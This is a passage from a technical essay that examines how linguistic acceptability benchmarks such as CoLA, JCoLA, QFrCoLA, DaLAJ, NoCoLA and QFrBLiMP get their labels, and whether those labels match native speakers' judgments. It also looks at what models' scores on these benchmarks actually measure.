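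They call 95% high, partly because psychologists conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, reject the comparison because the psychologists' 5% applies to a statistical test, and an informal judgment involves no test. They also calculate that a 5% failure rate would leave between one and two doubtful judgments in an average paper, which has 33 English examples.

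In their own study, Mahowald and colleagues tested 100 more contrasts from the same years of the journal. Participants significantly preferred the published "acceptable" sentence in 92 contrasts when rating sentences, in 92 when choosing between them, and in 89 on both tasks. In the forced-choice task, more than three quarters of the choices matched the published judgment in 81 contrasts, and more than nine tenths did in 52. These figures may slightly overstate agreement with the journal, because the researchers removed participants who chose the "acceptable" sentence less than 60% of the time. They assumed that these participants weren't doing the task, but the rule would also remove anyone who sincerely disagreed with the journal.

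They also propose a smaller check. A linguist who is confident about a contrast shows each of five people a different example of it and asks for their judgment. If all five agree with the linguist, at least three quarters of speakers probably would too. In simulations with the researchers' data, a little over half of the contrasts passed on average, and none of those that passed had shown a significant preference for the starred sentence in the full experiment. Benchmark builders could easily use this check on new labels.

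### Doubtful judgments in Hebrew and Japanese

A random sample includes many judgments that nobody would question. The study by Sprouse and colleagues, for example, included the starred sentence "Each other like Wallace and Greg". Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, argue that such sentences raise the success rate without answering the critics, who object to subtler cases. They therefore looked for published contrasts that they doubted as native speakers, and picked 14 in Hebrew and 14 in Japanese. They added four uncontroversial contrasts in each language for comparison.

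Volunteers recruited on Facebook, 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese, rated the sentences from 1 to 7. Their ratings clearly confirmed all eight uncontroversial contrasts. Seven of the 14 doubtful contrasts in Hebrew and ten of the 14 in Japanese matched the published judgments. In two of the Hebrew contrasts that did not match, the volunteers significantly preferred the sentence starred as unacceptable.

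Linzen and Oseki chose contrasts that they expected to fail, so these rates don't show how many Hebrew or Japanese judgments are wrong overall. They do show that a native speaker can often spot a bad judgment, and that such judgments still get published. Linzen and Oseki suspect that this happens more often in languages other than English, because few reviewers speak them. Their sample is consistent with this explanation but too small to prove it. The four Japanese contrasts from journals devoted to East Asian or Japanese linguistics all replicated, and the four that failed came from books or general journals.

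If speakers of two dialects had judged a contrast in opposite ways, the differences between their ratings should have formed two clusters, but Linzen and Oseki saw only one. This result doesn't apply directly to CoLA's eleven percentage points, but it is a reason not to assume that dialect accounts for most of them.

### From a contrast to a label

The headline figures in these studies concern pairs of sentences, while CoLA labels sentences one at a time. Vogel argues that confirming judgments about pairs does not validate labels on single sentences. Speakers never accept two sentences at exactly the same rate, so an experiment with enough participants will find a significant difference between almost any two. Confirming the direction of that difference tests the weakest claim a linguist could make. A linguist who stars a sentence should be predicting that speakers will reject it. Allowing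 for slips, Vogel thinks the linguist should explain the result if more than 20% of speakers accept a starred sentence or fewer than 80% accept an unmarked one. He accepts that most published judgments are reliable, and attributes the 95% figure to the size of the contrasts, most of which are large enough for a careful observer to notice without an experiment.

Two of Linzen and Oseki's contrasts illustrate his objection. The Hebrew sentence "Ne'elmu ha-sfarim me-ha-sifriya", literally "Disappeared the books from the library", is starred in the literature. Participants preferred the version with the subject first, but they still gave the starred sentence an average of 6.06 out of 7, higher than the average for nine of the 14 unstarred sentences in the doubtful contrasts. In Japanese, the unstarred "Dare-ga naze nani-o katta no?" ("Who bought what why?") was rated higher than its starred partner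 but averaged only 2.89. Both pairs would work in a minimal-pair benchmark, because participants preferred the unstarred sentence in each. In CoLA's format, the Hebrew sentence would be labelled "unacceptable" and the Japanese one "acceptable", and participants' ratings would support neither label.

In a secondary analysis, Sprouse and colleagues treated their English sentences individually and looked for the rating that best separated the starred sentences from the unmarked ones. Even the best dividing line misclassified 27 or 28 of the 285 sentences, or nearly 10%, most of them unmarked sentences with low ratings. They caution that this figure may overstate the real disagreement, because different linguists may put the boundary between good and bad in different places. That is a fair defence of the linguists, but such differences would still be a problem for CoLA, which combines the stars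 of 23 publications as if they all meant the same thing.

Juzek and Häussler (2020) make the fullest case for testing sentences one at a time, in *Data convergence in syntactic theory and the role of sentence pairs*. They point out that linguists often compare three or more sentences, or discuss an acceptable sentence without an unacceptable partner. They took 50 starred and 50 unmarked sentences, unpaired, from *Linguistic Inquiry* and asked people to rate each on a seven-point scale. Linguists and participants agreed well overall but differed on many sentences.

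Of the 2,619 plain acceptability judgments that Juzek and Häussler collected from the journal, 81% came from papers whose authors used at least three grades. An author who can mark an awkward sentence "??" has less need to star it than one who uses only stars, but CoLA gives both authors' starred sentences the same label. This might be one reason classifiers trained on 17 of CoLA's sources generally did worse on the other six, with an average MCC of 0.22 compared with 0.35 on new sentences from the 17. Warstadt and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the classifiers had specialised in the constructions their training sources discuss, and nobody has separated the two effects.

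Juzek and Häussler also describe a process of community agreement behind published judgments. Linguists usually try their examples on colleagues and students before submitting a paper, and reviewers and readers then object to judgments they don't share. Some judgments go back decades. For example, the star on "What did who buy there?" in a 2006 article rests on work from the early 1970s. Such agreement is a partial answer to the charge that a label is one person's opinion.

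Linguists judge whether a sentence sounds bad and also reason about why, so a star in their publications can mark it as ungrammatical, unacceptable or both. CoLA's labels come from these publications and therefore record what linguists concluded about each sentence. Their conclusions usually match speakers' intuitions, but linguists sometimes deliberately depart from those intuitions.

### JCoLA and ItaCoLA

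CoLA became part of GLUE, a collection of language tests for AI models, and researchers adapted its format for other languages. Trotta and colleagues released an Italian version, ItaCoLA, in 2021. JCoLA (Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki, 2023) contains 10,020 Japanese sentences, 86% of them from textbooks and handbooks and the rest from 26 articles in the *Journal of East Asian Linguistics*. Models train only on the textbook sentences, so the journal sentences test whether what they learned carries over to subtler constructions.

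Someya and colleagues treated doubtful examples more strictly than CoLA's builders had. They removed sentences marked "?", "(?)" or "%", sentences whose acceptability varied between speakers according to the original author, and sentences that were unacceptable only in a certain context. Because this removed more unacceptable sentences than acceptable ones, 82% of their corpus is acceptable, compared with 70.5% of CoLA.

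Someya and colleagues used online workers instead of linguistics students for their human check. On a sample of 200 textbook sentences, the workers' majority judgment matched the published label 79.5% of the time, compared with 87% for CoLA. The difference could come from the workers' lack of training or from the Japanese literature itself, and the check can't separate the two. The workers also judged all 1,751 journal sentences, and the researchers deleted the 380 (22%) on which the majority disagreed with the linguist.

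The labels of the remaining journal sentences all match the workers' majority, but only because the sentences that didn't match were deleted. JCoLA's textbook sentences did not go through this filter, so their labels record only a linguist's judgment, and if the sample is typical, about a fifth of them contradict the majority of workers.

This affects how to read JCoLA's comparison of models with people. On the textbook sentences, the best model matched 86.4% of the labels and individual workers matched 76%. Unlike the workers, the model had trained on 6,919 labels from the same books, so it could have learned how the linguists who wrote them judge sentences. On the journal sentences, the workers did better, matching 85.4% of the labels compared with 82.2% for the best model. Someya and colleagues suggest that models may not capture the more complex constructions. Another possible explanation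 is that the deletions raised the workers' score by removing every sentence on which most workers had disagreed with the label. The best model's MCC was higher on the journal sentences (0.51) than on the textbook sentences (0.46), so it is not clear that the journal sentences were harder for it.

Deleting disputed sentences hides where linguists and speakers differ. The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset for English and CoLAC for Chinese keep both groups' judgments instead.

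## Labels taken from language authorities and corrected essays

Language offices publish advice on what to write and what to avoid, and teachers mark errors and supply corrections. Benchmark builders have turned this advice and these corrections into gold labels, which lets them label thousands of sentences without asking speakers for new judgments.

### A usage guide as the source of labels

The French benchmark in *QFrCoLA* (Beauchemin and Khoury, 2025) takes most of its sentences from the Banque de dépannage linguistique, an online usage guide from the Office québécois de la langue française, the Quebec government's language office. Each of the guide's 2,667 articles covers a point such as the adverb "alentour" ("around"). Linguists wrote the examples, which appear in green if the office considers them correct and in red if it doesn't. Beauchemin and Khoury extracted 25,153 examples by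 hand and labelled the green ones grammatical and the red ones ungrammatical.

| Category | Sentences | Labelled acceptable | Rejected wording | Accepted wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morphology** | 10,642 | 68% | Sa maison est neuf. | Sa maison est neuve. ("His house is new.") |
| **Semantics** | 5,442 | 73% | Le vieil homme s'est levé debout. | Le vieil homme s'est levé. ("The old man stood up.") |
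| **Syntax** | 5,152 | 77% | dès en arrivant | dès son arrivée ("as soon as he arrived") |
| **Anglicism** | 3,917 | 57% | rencontrer les besoins de l'enfant | répondre aux besoins de l'enfant ("meet the child's needs") |

The red examples are wrong for different reasons. "Sa maison est neuf" combines a feminine noun with a masculine adjective, which is an agreement error like "The cats annoys Tim". French speakers would presumably reject it even if the office had not marked it wrong. "S'est levé debout" is marked red because it is repetitive, since "debout" ("upright") adds nothing to the verb. "Rencontrer les besoins" copies the English phrase "meet the needs", but "rencontrer" is ordinarily used for meeting a person. The phrase's word order and agreement are correct, so it must be marked red for the borrowed meaning.

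Another 2,675 sentences come from "Dire, Ne pas dire" ("Say, don't say"), a column on the website of the Académie française. Its articles list examples under two headings, "on dit" ("one says") and "on ne dit pas" ("one doesn't say"). One article that Beauchemin and Khoury reproduce accepts "Je trouve que c'est dur quand même" ("I think it's hard all the same") and rejects "Je trouve c'est dur quand même", which leaves out the conjunction "que" ("that"). Vogel's paradox of taboos applies here, since the Académie would have little reason to warn against the shorter sentence if nobody said it. CoLA's builders, by contrast, excluded violations of taught rules.

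Beauchemin and Khoury acknowledge in a footnote that the Quebec government created the office to "protect" the province's French culture, and that one can call it a political initiative and its guide a biased source. They answer that the guide's grammar resembles what French speakers accept elsewhere, for example in Belgium and Switzerland. This is a reasonable defence of the labels on agreement and word order, but it is weaker for anglicisms, because an office whose job is to protect French has a motive to reject an English borrowing however many people use it.

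Two authorities can also disagree. According to Beauchemin and Khoury, the Quebec office accepts both "autrice" and "auteure" for a female author, while the Académie accepts only "auteure".

### Why models did worst on anglicisms

Beauchemin and Khoury fine-tuned several language models, continuing their training on 15,846 of the office's labelled sentences, and tested them on 7,546 others. CamemBERT, a model trained on French text, matched 82.9% of the labels, with an MCC of 0.578. A model that labelled every sentence "acceptable" would match 69.5%.

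The next table gives CamemBERT's results by category. The fourth column, calculated from the published accuracies, is the share of errors made by the model that always answers "acceptable" which CamemBERT avoided.

| Category | Accuracy of always answering "acceptable" | CamemBERT's accuracy | Errors avoided | CamemBERT's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Syntax** | 77.2% | 88.6% | 50% | 0.654 |
| **Semantics** | 73.0% | 85.8% | 48% | 0.620 |
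| **Morphology** | 68.3% | 81.8% | 43% | 0.563 |
| **Anglicism** | 57.2% | 74.4% | 40% | 0.506 |

CamemBERT's accuracy on anglicisms is more than seven points below its accuracy in any other category. Much of this gap arises because anglicisms have the largest share of unacceptable sentences. CamemBERT's accuracy on them is 17 points higher than that of a model that labels every sentence acceptable, a larger gain than in any other category. Its MCC is still lowest on anglicisms, so they do seem harder, but only slightly harder than morphology.

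Beauchemin and Khoury suggest that the models' original training text contained many anglicisms. They cite research showing that English words and structures are common on the web and appear even in official educational texts. They add that exposure to English may lead XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that did worse than CamemBERT, to assign a higher probability to English-like French. They also mention that anglicisms have the fewest training examples of any category.

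They did not count how often the rejected phrases occur in the training text, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. It may also be that anglicisms have to be learned one at a time. A model that learns why "neuf" is wrong after "maison" can apply the rule to thousands of other nouns and adjectives, but learning that the office rejects "rencontrer les besoins" is little help with the next borrowed phrase. Comparing frequent and rare anglicisms could help distinguish the two explanations, because only the first predicts that models will wrongly accept the frequent ones more often.

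French speakers wrote most of the French text on which these models trained. A model that accepts "rencontrer les besoins" because French speakers often write it has learned a descriptive norm, and it scores lower because the office's norm is different. If Beauchemin and Khoury are right, the model's errors on such phrases would show how far the office's norm is from common usage rather than how little French the model knows.

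The researchers also tested eight open models of roughly seven or eight billion parameters without training them on any labels. Their MCCs on the office's sentences ranged from -0.011 to 0.020, which is no better than chance. Beauchemin and Khoury conclude that these models had not learned to judge Quebec French. But the six that they also tested on CoLA did almost as badly in English, with MCCs between -0.043 and 0.073. It is hard to believe that models such as Llama 3.1 knew no English grammar, so the low scores are more likely due to the method used to get answers from the models.

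The results of these eight models don't support the explanation about anglicisms either. Beauchemin and Khoury write that the models did worse on anglicisms than on the other categories, but in their published results four of the eight were most accurate on anglicisms, one of them equally accurate on morphology.

### Does a hard test measure acceptability?

Beauchemin and Khoury say their examples illustrate "linguistic norms rather than speakers' feelings". They still conclude that the dataset is similar to acceptability judgment, on the grounds that it is challenging for models.

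QFrCoLA was not unusually hard in the experiments reported in its paper. Comparable models for seven other languages, each fine-tuned on its own language's benchmark, all had a lower MCC than CamemBERT had on QFrCoLA. The English model, for example, scored 0.544 on CoLA and the Russian one 0.379 on RuCoLA. The models and the amounts of training data differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to difficulty.

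Even equal difficulty would not show that two benchmarks measure the same thing. Students may find a history exam and a chemistry exam equally hard. The point also holds for a single set of sentences with two sets of labels, one from the office and one from a majority vote of speakers. Suppose a model's answers have a correlation of *a* with the office's labels and *b* with the speakers' labels. The correlation *r* between the two sets of labels must then lie within these limits:

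$$
ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}
$$

If *a* and *b* both equal CamemBERT's score of 0.578, *r* can be anything from about -0.33 to 1. The model could therefore get the same two scores whether the office and the speakers agreed on every sentence or disagreed on more than half of them.

Speakers' judgments would be the best evidence for Beauchemin and Khoury's conclusion. Researchers could ask Quebecers who had not seen the colours to judge a random sample from each category, then compare the majority verdict with the office's labels. They could then compare the level of agreement with that found in the human checks on CoLA and JCoLA. The result for each category would matter more than the average, because high agreement on "neuf" could hide low agreement on "rencontrer les besoins". Native speakers have since judged examples of this kind for QFrBLiMP,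 a related benchmark of minimal pairs.

Participants might agree with the office partly because some will have learned its rules at school. Recordings of their speech could show whether those who reject an anglicism also use it, as Labov's Philadelphians did with "anymore". Researchers could also train a classifier on speakers' judgments and test it on the office's labels. If the judgments and labels record the same property, the classifier should predict both about equally well.

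Beauchemin and Khoury ran a test of this kind, taking models trained on the Quebec office's labels and testing them on the Académie's. CamemBERT's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 62.7%, in a set where always answering "acceptable" gives 53.9%, and its MCC halved to 0.286. They attribute the fall to overfitting, in which models learn peculiarities of their training examples, and to differences between French in Quebec and in France.

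The Académie's column also covers different topics. It deals with anglicisms, new words, stretched meanings and faulty uses, so it may contain more of what the models already found hard. Some of the earlier success may also have come from familiar phrases. Beauchemin and Khoury don't mention keeping examples from the same article together when they split the office's sentences, so a model could be trained on one sentence with "rencontrer les besoins" and tested on another. Classifiers trained on CoLA also do worse on publications they haven't seen, so this kind of drop isn't unique to official labels. But if one authority's labels are a weak guide to another's, there is no reason to assume they are a good guide to speakers' judgments.

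### From a corrected essay to a labelled sentence

Essays by language learners contain many sentences that native speakers would never write, and somebody has often corrected them already. Volodina, Mohammed and Klezl (2021), in *DaLAJ*, used such corrections to build a Swedish benchmark. Their source was SweLL, a collection that includes 502 corrected essays by adults learning Swedish. An essay sentence becomes a set of benchmark items in four steps:

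1. A corrector rewrites the essay in standard Swedish.
2. An annotator tags every change with its type, such as "wrong word" or "word formation". The 502 essays have 29,285 of these tags.
3. The benchmark builders take the corrected sentence and put one of the learner's errors back into it. They repeat this for each error.
4. Each sentence with an error gets the label "unacceptable", and the fully corrected sentence gets the label "acceptable".

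Suppose a learner of English writes "She have two childs", and a teacher corrects it to "She has two children". The procedure produces two unacceptable sentences that the learner didn't write, "She have two children" and "She has two childs". *DaLAJ-GED* (Volodina, Mohammad and colleagues, 2023), an enlarged version of the benchmark, calls such sentences "hybrid" because they are neither original nor artificial.

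The 2021 version of DaLAJ has 4,798 pairs and covers only word choice and word formation. DaLAJ-GED has 44,654 sentences and adds spelling, punctuation, inflection and syntax. One of its unacceptable sentences is "Är de verkligen viktigaste i livet?" ("Are they really most important in life?"), which lacks the article "det". The essays had too few error-free sentences to balance the classes, so Volodina and colleagues added correct ones from Swedish coursebooks of matching difficulty. A classifier might therefore label some sentences correctly by recognising coursebook style. The best model matched 87.7% of the labels, but the researchers left a comparison with human judges for future work.

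### What a corrector counts as wrong

In the 2021 paper, Volodina and colleagues call the labels reliable because they come from experts, namely "teachers, assessors or trained assistants". For SweLL, the experts were a team of four with knowledge of linguistics, Swedish norms and Swedish as a second language. In the team's public rules, *Normalization guidelines*, Rudebeck, Sundberg and Wirén (2021) required a colleague to check each corrector's first 20 texts and told correctors to seek a second opinion on difficult cases.

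The guidelines are more tolerant than a usage guide. They define standard Swedish to include any construction that is widespread in carefully edited prose of any genre. Where two spellings are common or a central dictionary lists both, such as "mejl" and "mail" for "email", the corrector must keep the learner's choice, even if an authority recommends the other. Correctors also accept many sentences that join two main clauses with only a comma.

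The difference from Quebec is clearest with foreign words. A Swedish corrector keeps a foreign word if it has become part of written Swedish, even if dictionaries don't list it. A deliberate switch into another language can also stay if it suits the text. Rudebeck and colleagues let a learner describe a bathroom as "basic", but another learner's "Jag och min family" ("I and my family") appears in DaLAJ as an error, with the Swedish "familj" as its correction. The correctors had to decide whether a Swedish writer would use the word there, whereas the Quebec office can reject a phrase even if people in Quebec commonly write it.

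The SweLL standard is therefore close to a descriptive norm, though one of edited writing rather than speech, and it enters the benchmark through the judgment of one or two people. Unlike an academy, whose rulings apply to everyone who uses a form, a corrector judges one sentence in one essay, after working out what the learner wanted to say.

Academies warn native speakers against things they are likely to say, whereas many corrections in learners' essays concern things no native speaker would say. Labels from essays should therefore match native speakers' intuitions on most errors of inflection and word order, although the benchmarks' builders have not tested this.

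Correctors have to make choices that no rule settles. Rudebeck and colleagues admit that correction involves "an element of subjectivity" and give an example in which a learner lists kinds of black-market service. A corrector can keep the list in one sentence or start a new sentence with "Exempel på detta är" ("Examples of this are"). DaLAJ-GED leaves out sentences that a corrector split or joined, so splitting this one would remove the several items it could otherwise supply.

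*SVALA*, a paper on the software used for SweLL, reports that a learner's sentence can usually be corrected in more than one way and that annotators often disagree. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two teachers can agree that a word is wrong but replace it with different words. But correctors also change things that break no rule. The guidelines let them add commas to make a long sentence easier to read, and DaLAJ-GED's error types include punctuation. Some of its "incorrect" sentences may therefore only be harder to read than the corrected versions.

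SweLL's *Correction annotation guidelines and codebook* uses the term "correction annotation" instead of "error annotation" because each tag records a difference between the learner's text and one interpretation of it. Anyone who turns these corrections into benchmark labels adds the stronger claim that the learner's sentence is unacceptable.

### Sentences that are wrong only in context

Turning corrections into labels causes trouble when a sentence is good Swedish but not what the learner meant. One learner wrote "Alla blir busiga med sociala medier", meaning that everyone is busy with social media. "Busig" looks like "busy" but means "mischievous", so the corrector replaced it. A reader without that context could take the sentence as a grammatical remark about people misbehaving online, yet DaLAJ labels it unacceptable. CoLA excludes sentences of this kind.

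Volodina and colleagues found more cases when they examined their classifiers' poor results on word choice. "Ni får inte" ("You may not") is a complete and correct Swedish sentence, but the corrector changed "får" ("may") to "måste" ("must") to fit the rest of the essay. In another, the corrector replaced "personer" ("persons") with "människor" ("people"). Volodina and colleagues concede that such corrections can be a matter of taste or style. Their best classifier matched only 58% of the labels in a set where half the sentences were correct. The classifiers were weak by later standards, but even a fluent Swedish speaker would have to guess some of these labels.

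*Exploring Linguistic Acceptability in Swedish Learners' Language* (Klezl, Mohammed and Volodina, 2022) places the DaLAJ task on the border between acceptability judgment and grammatical error detection. The two differ in how much context is available. A writing aid can use the rest of the essay to work out that "busiga" should be "upptagna" ("busy"), but a person judging an isolated sentence can only say whether it sounds possible.

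### Norwegian exam essays

NoCoLA applies the DaLAJ method to Norwegian on a larger scale. Jentoft and Samuel (2023), in *NoCoLA*, took their sentences from ASK, a collection of essays from two language exams. Native speakers had corrected 1,935 exam submissions by hand. Tenfjord, Meurer and Hofland (2006), in *The ASK Corpus*, explain that every error tag in the collection comes with a correct form, so Jentoft and Samuel's program could put errors back into the corrected text one at a time. This produced 99,115 minimal pairs. A version for classifiers has 144,867 single sentences, of which 31.5% are acceptable.

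Many of the pairs test a recognisable point of Norwegian. In "Jeg er ikke nordmann, med jeg trives i Norge", the learner wrote "med" ("with") instead of "men" ("but") in a sentence meaning "I'm not Norwegian, but I enjoy living in Norway". Others test only the conventions of writing. A model trained on English, which Jentoft and Samuel included as a baseline, chose the right sentence in 51% of the pairs about inflection, about what guessing would give. It chose correctly in 79% of the pairs about punctuation and 83% of those about capital letters, so a model can evidently get many pairs of these two kinds right without knowing Norwegian grammar.

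The larger version of NB-BERT, a Norwegian model, got 95% of the inflection pairs right but only 17% of the capitalization pairs, because its training text contained no capital letters. Combining the two figures in one score would make the model look worse at grammar than it was.

The models trained on Norwegian or other Scandinavian text chose correctly in about 90% of pairs overall. Jentoft and Samuel note that the errors in the benchmark occur in the proportions in which learners made them, so it tests whether a model can tell acceptable Norwegian text from unacceptable text, not whether it has mastered the full range of Norwegian grammar. A construction that learners avoid, or always get right, will hardly appear.

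### Danish errors inserted by a program

The Danish benchmark DaLA resembles DaLAJ in name and format, but its sentences come from published Danish texts instead of learners. Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) assumed that these sentences were correct and wrote programs to insert one error into each. The standard version has 1,664 pairs. They wanted errors that native speakers commonly make, and chose most of them from "Typiske Problemer" ("Common Problems"), an advice list by the Danish Language Council and the Society of Danish Language and Literature. The list relies on the official spelling rules and on reference works about Danish.

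An authority's advice therefore decides what counts as wrong, as in Quebec, but convenience also affected which errors were included. Barmina and colleagues scored each problem on the list partly on how easily a program could create the error and how reliably the result would be wrong. They ended up with 14 types, including confusing "ligge" ("lie") with "lægge" ("lay") and swapping "nogle" and "nogen", two words for "some" or "any" that sound alike. A Dane who mixes up "nogle" and "nogen" in writing may have said the sentence correctly aloud, so the label can record a spelling norm that makes no difference in speech.

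The researchers checked whether the inserted errors made the sentences wrong. They ran nearly all the types through a commercial grammar checker, and a native speaker with experience in linguistics and dictionary-making reviewed sentences that the checker had not flagged as expected. Averaged across error types, about 96% of the altered sentences were wrong. For changes to the genitive, only 80% were wrong, and the rest were still good Danish.

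Nine of the ten models that Barmina and colleagues tested did worse on DaLA than on ScaLA, an older benchmark made by deleting or swapping words. Their MCCs were 0.06 lower on average. Barmina and colleagues present this as evidence that DaLA is more rigorous and closer to real Danish errors. They may be right, since Danes are more likely to confuse "ligge" and "lægge" than to drop a random word. But models may also find such errors harder to reject because the errors are common in their training text, and labelling good sentences "unacceptable" would also make a benchmark harder.

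## Native speakers tested on an authority's examples

Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) built the 1,761 minimal pairs in *QFrBLiMP* from the same 25,153 sentences in the Quebec office's usage guide that QFrCoLA started from. Twelve native speakers of Quebec French then chose one sentence from each pair. Every pair has both an official label and a speakers' vote, and researchers can compare a model's choices with either.

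The pairs cover 20 phenomena. One pair contrasts "elles se sont senties très fatiguées" ("they felt very tired") with a version in which "senti" lacks its feminine plural ending. Another contrasts "toxicomane" ("drug addict") with the anglicism "addict". The labels follow the guide's green and red marks.

The voters were undergraduates who answered an advertisement on their university's job board. They worked online for up to 20 hours at the university's hourly rate. They saw the two sentences of each pair in random order.

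### Agreement with each other and with the office

Beauchemin and colleagues report how often the students agreed with one another, using a measure called Worker Agreement With Aggregate (WAWA). It is the average share of votes that went to the more popular sentence. With *N* pairs, twelve voters and *m*<sub>i</sub> votes for the more popular sentence in pair *i*, the formula is:

$$
\mathrm{WAWA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{12}
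$$

This figure doesn't depend on the official labels. If all twelve students broke an official rule in the same way, their agreement would be 100%, but their majority judgment would match none of the labels. Agreement can't fall below 50%, and twelve people tossing coins would average about 61%.

The table gives the preprint's figures for six phenomena, with the scores of three models that have about 560 million, 9 billion and 72 billion parameters.

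| Phenomenon | Pairs | Agreement among students | Majority matches label | Bloom-560m | Gemma-2-9b | Qwen2.5-72b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Endings -é and -er** | 100 | 96.1% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| **Negation with "ne"** | 114 | 91.3% | 93.0% | 88.6% | 94.7% | 96.5% |
| **Question islands** | 60 | 83.8% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| **Word choice** | 113 | 78.7% | 81.4% | 62.0% | 67.3% | 64.6% |
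| **Subject islands** | 60 | 75.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| **Prepositions without an object** | 63 | 69.8% | 84.1% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Across all 20 phenomena, the majority chose the labelled sentence in 1,565 of the 1,761 pairs (88.9%). The corresponding figures were 87% for CoLA and 79.5% for JCoLA's textbook sentences. But those checks used single sentences, and forced choice is more sensitive to small differences.

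The students agreed almost unanimously about the endings -é and -er, but their majority contradicted seven of the 100 labels. "Mangé" ("eaten") and "manger" ("to eat") sound the same, so the label on "À quelle heure avez-vous manger?" ("What time did you eat?") records a spelling rule, as with "nogle" and "nogen" in Danish. The labels are probably correct, because two models matched all 100 of them, which would be unlikely if seven were wrong.

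### Choosing the well-written sentence

According to the paper's abstract, the students selected the sentence they felt was grammatical. But the question on their screens was which sentence they judged "bien écrite", or well written. People can say a sentence and still think it badly written, as with Vogel's grammatical taboos.

Written French puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it, but in conversation speakers usually drop "ne". One of the 114 pairs on negation contrasts "je ne pouvais pas compter sur vous" ("I couldn't count on you") with "je pouvais pas compter sur vous", in a line of dialogue where the shorter form would be natural. The majority chose the version with "ne" in 106 of these pairs. The students probably don't speak that way, so their votes are poor evidence of how they talk, though good evidence that they know the written rule.

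The students had also read an annotation guide and practised on 15 pairs, after which the researchers gave them feedback and advised them on which phenomena to be careful about. The paper does not specify these phenomena or what counted as a correct practice answer. If the feedback followed the office's colours, it taught the students to reproduce the labels that their votes were supposed to check.

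Fifteen practice pairs probably had less influence than years of French lessons at school. Still, Beauchemin and colleagues interpret high agreement as a sign that their guidelines are clear, which implies that the guidelines helped produce it. A speaker intuition is an immediate judgment made without a rule book, and these votes fit that description only loosely. Asking a second, untrained group what people say would show how much the guidelines and the wording of the question affected the votes.

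### Where the island pairs came from

An island is a part of a sentence that a question word or relative pronoun can't move out of. English speakers can say "Ann cried because Tom broke the vase" but not "\*What did Ann cry because Tom broke?" The term comes from the linguist John Ross, whose 1967 dissertation is one of CoLA's main sources. QFrBLiMP has four categories of islands, with 60 pairs in each.

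Beauchemin and colleagues say that all their pairs come from the office's guide, but they name no article about islands. A usage guide would have little reason to include one, because hardly anyone needs a warning against sentences like the one about Ann. The researchers describe changing the guide's sentences by hand, and the identical totals suggest that they made island pairs until they had enough. If so, the labels on those pairs are a linguist's conclusions about altered sentences, and a student who rejects a label is not disagreeing with the office.

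The published examples are also doubtful tests of islands. In three of the four categories, the supposedly unacceptable sentence simply lacks an object pronoun:

- **Subject island:** The acceptable sentence is "La mélodie que l'oreille qui la reçoit apprécie touche l'âme" ("The melody that the ear that receives it appreciates touches the soul"), and the other omits "la" ("it"). Both versions put three verbs close together, like the sentence about the patient, the nurse and the clinic, so readers may overlook the missing pronoun.
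- **Adjunct island:** "Martin a mangé le gâteau qui cuisait pendant que Noella le tournait" means that Martin ate the baking cake while Noella turned it. Without "le" ("it"), the sentence is still good French, but Noella herself is turning. CoLA's builders excluded sentences that are wrong only under one meaning.
- **Question island:** The two versions end in "si vous le voulez" and "si vous voulez". Both are ordinary ways of saying "if you like", and neither contains an embedded question.

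Gemma-2-9b matched 98.3% of the labels on subject islands, compared with 75% for the students' majority. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that models apply such abstract rules with a logical precision that people lack. There is reason to doubt this in the results of CamemBERT-large, a bigger version of the French model tested on QFrCoLA. It matched 93.3% of the labels on subject islands and 100% on adjunct islands, but did no better than guessing on past participle agreement (48.5%) and verb inflection (39%), so it is unlikely to have mastered the rules for islands.

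The scoring method offers another explanation. Beauchemin and colleagues compared sentences by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a sentence *s* of |*s*| tokens (words or pieces of words), it is:

$$
\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)
$$

Here *P* is the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the sentence with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Perplexity averages over tokens, so adding an easily predicted word can lower it. Suppose the log probabilities of a ten-token sentence add up to -40. Its perplexity is *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. Adding a pronoun with a log probability of -1, with nothing else changed, gives a total of -41 over 11 tokens and a perplexity of about 42. The longer sentence is chosen even though its string probability is lower. A model could therefore do well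 on these pairs by favouring the sentence with the pronoun, regardless of what it had learned about islands.

### Prepositions without an object

French speakers, like English speakers, can leave a preposition without an object after it, though not in all the same constructions. *Concurrent models and cross-linguistic analogies in the study of prepositional stranding* (2011) reports that many forms of popular spoken French allow this in main clauses, as in "il veut pas payer pour" ("he doesn't want to pay for it"). Linguists call this an orphaned preposition. Speakers in fewer places and social groups use it in relative clauses, such as "j'avais pas personne à parler avec" ("I had no one to talk to").

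Many people blame English for the relative clauses. In *Phrase-final prepositions in Quebec French*, Poplack, Zentz and Dion (2011) call stranding, the use of a bare preposition in such clauses, a "stereotypical non-standard feature" of North American French. They investigated whether it came from English and whether bilingual speakers had spread it, and they describe Quebec French as resisting convergence with English. The answer may differ elsewhere in Canada, since Therrien (2023) argues that the French of Lafontaine, a small town in Ontario, has true stranding equivalent to that of English. Whatever its origin, the construction exists in Canadian speech and has a bad reputation, so it fits the definition of a stigmatised construction.

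The QFrBLiMP paper is inconsistent about which sentence is acceptable. Its definition requires an object, sometimes a pronoun, after the preposition. But in its example, "contre" has no object in the acceptable sentence, "La poutre que Michel s'est cogné la tête contre semble très dure" ("The beam that Michel hit his head on seems very hard"). The other version has "contre elle" ("against it"), and the pronoun "elle" is marked as the error. A careful writer of formal French would use neither sentence and would begin the clause with "contre laquelle" ("against which"). Students who disliked both sentences still had to choose one, which may be why they agreed so little.

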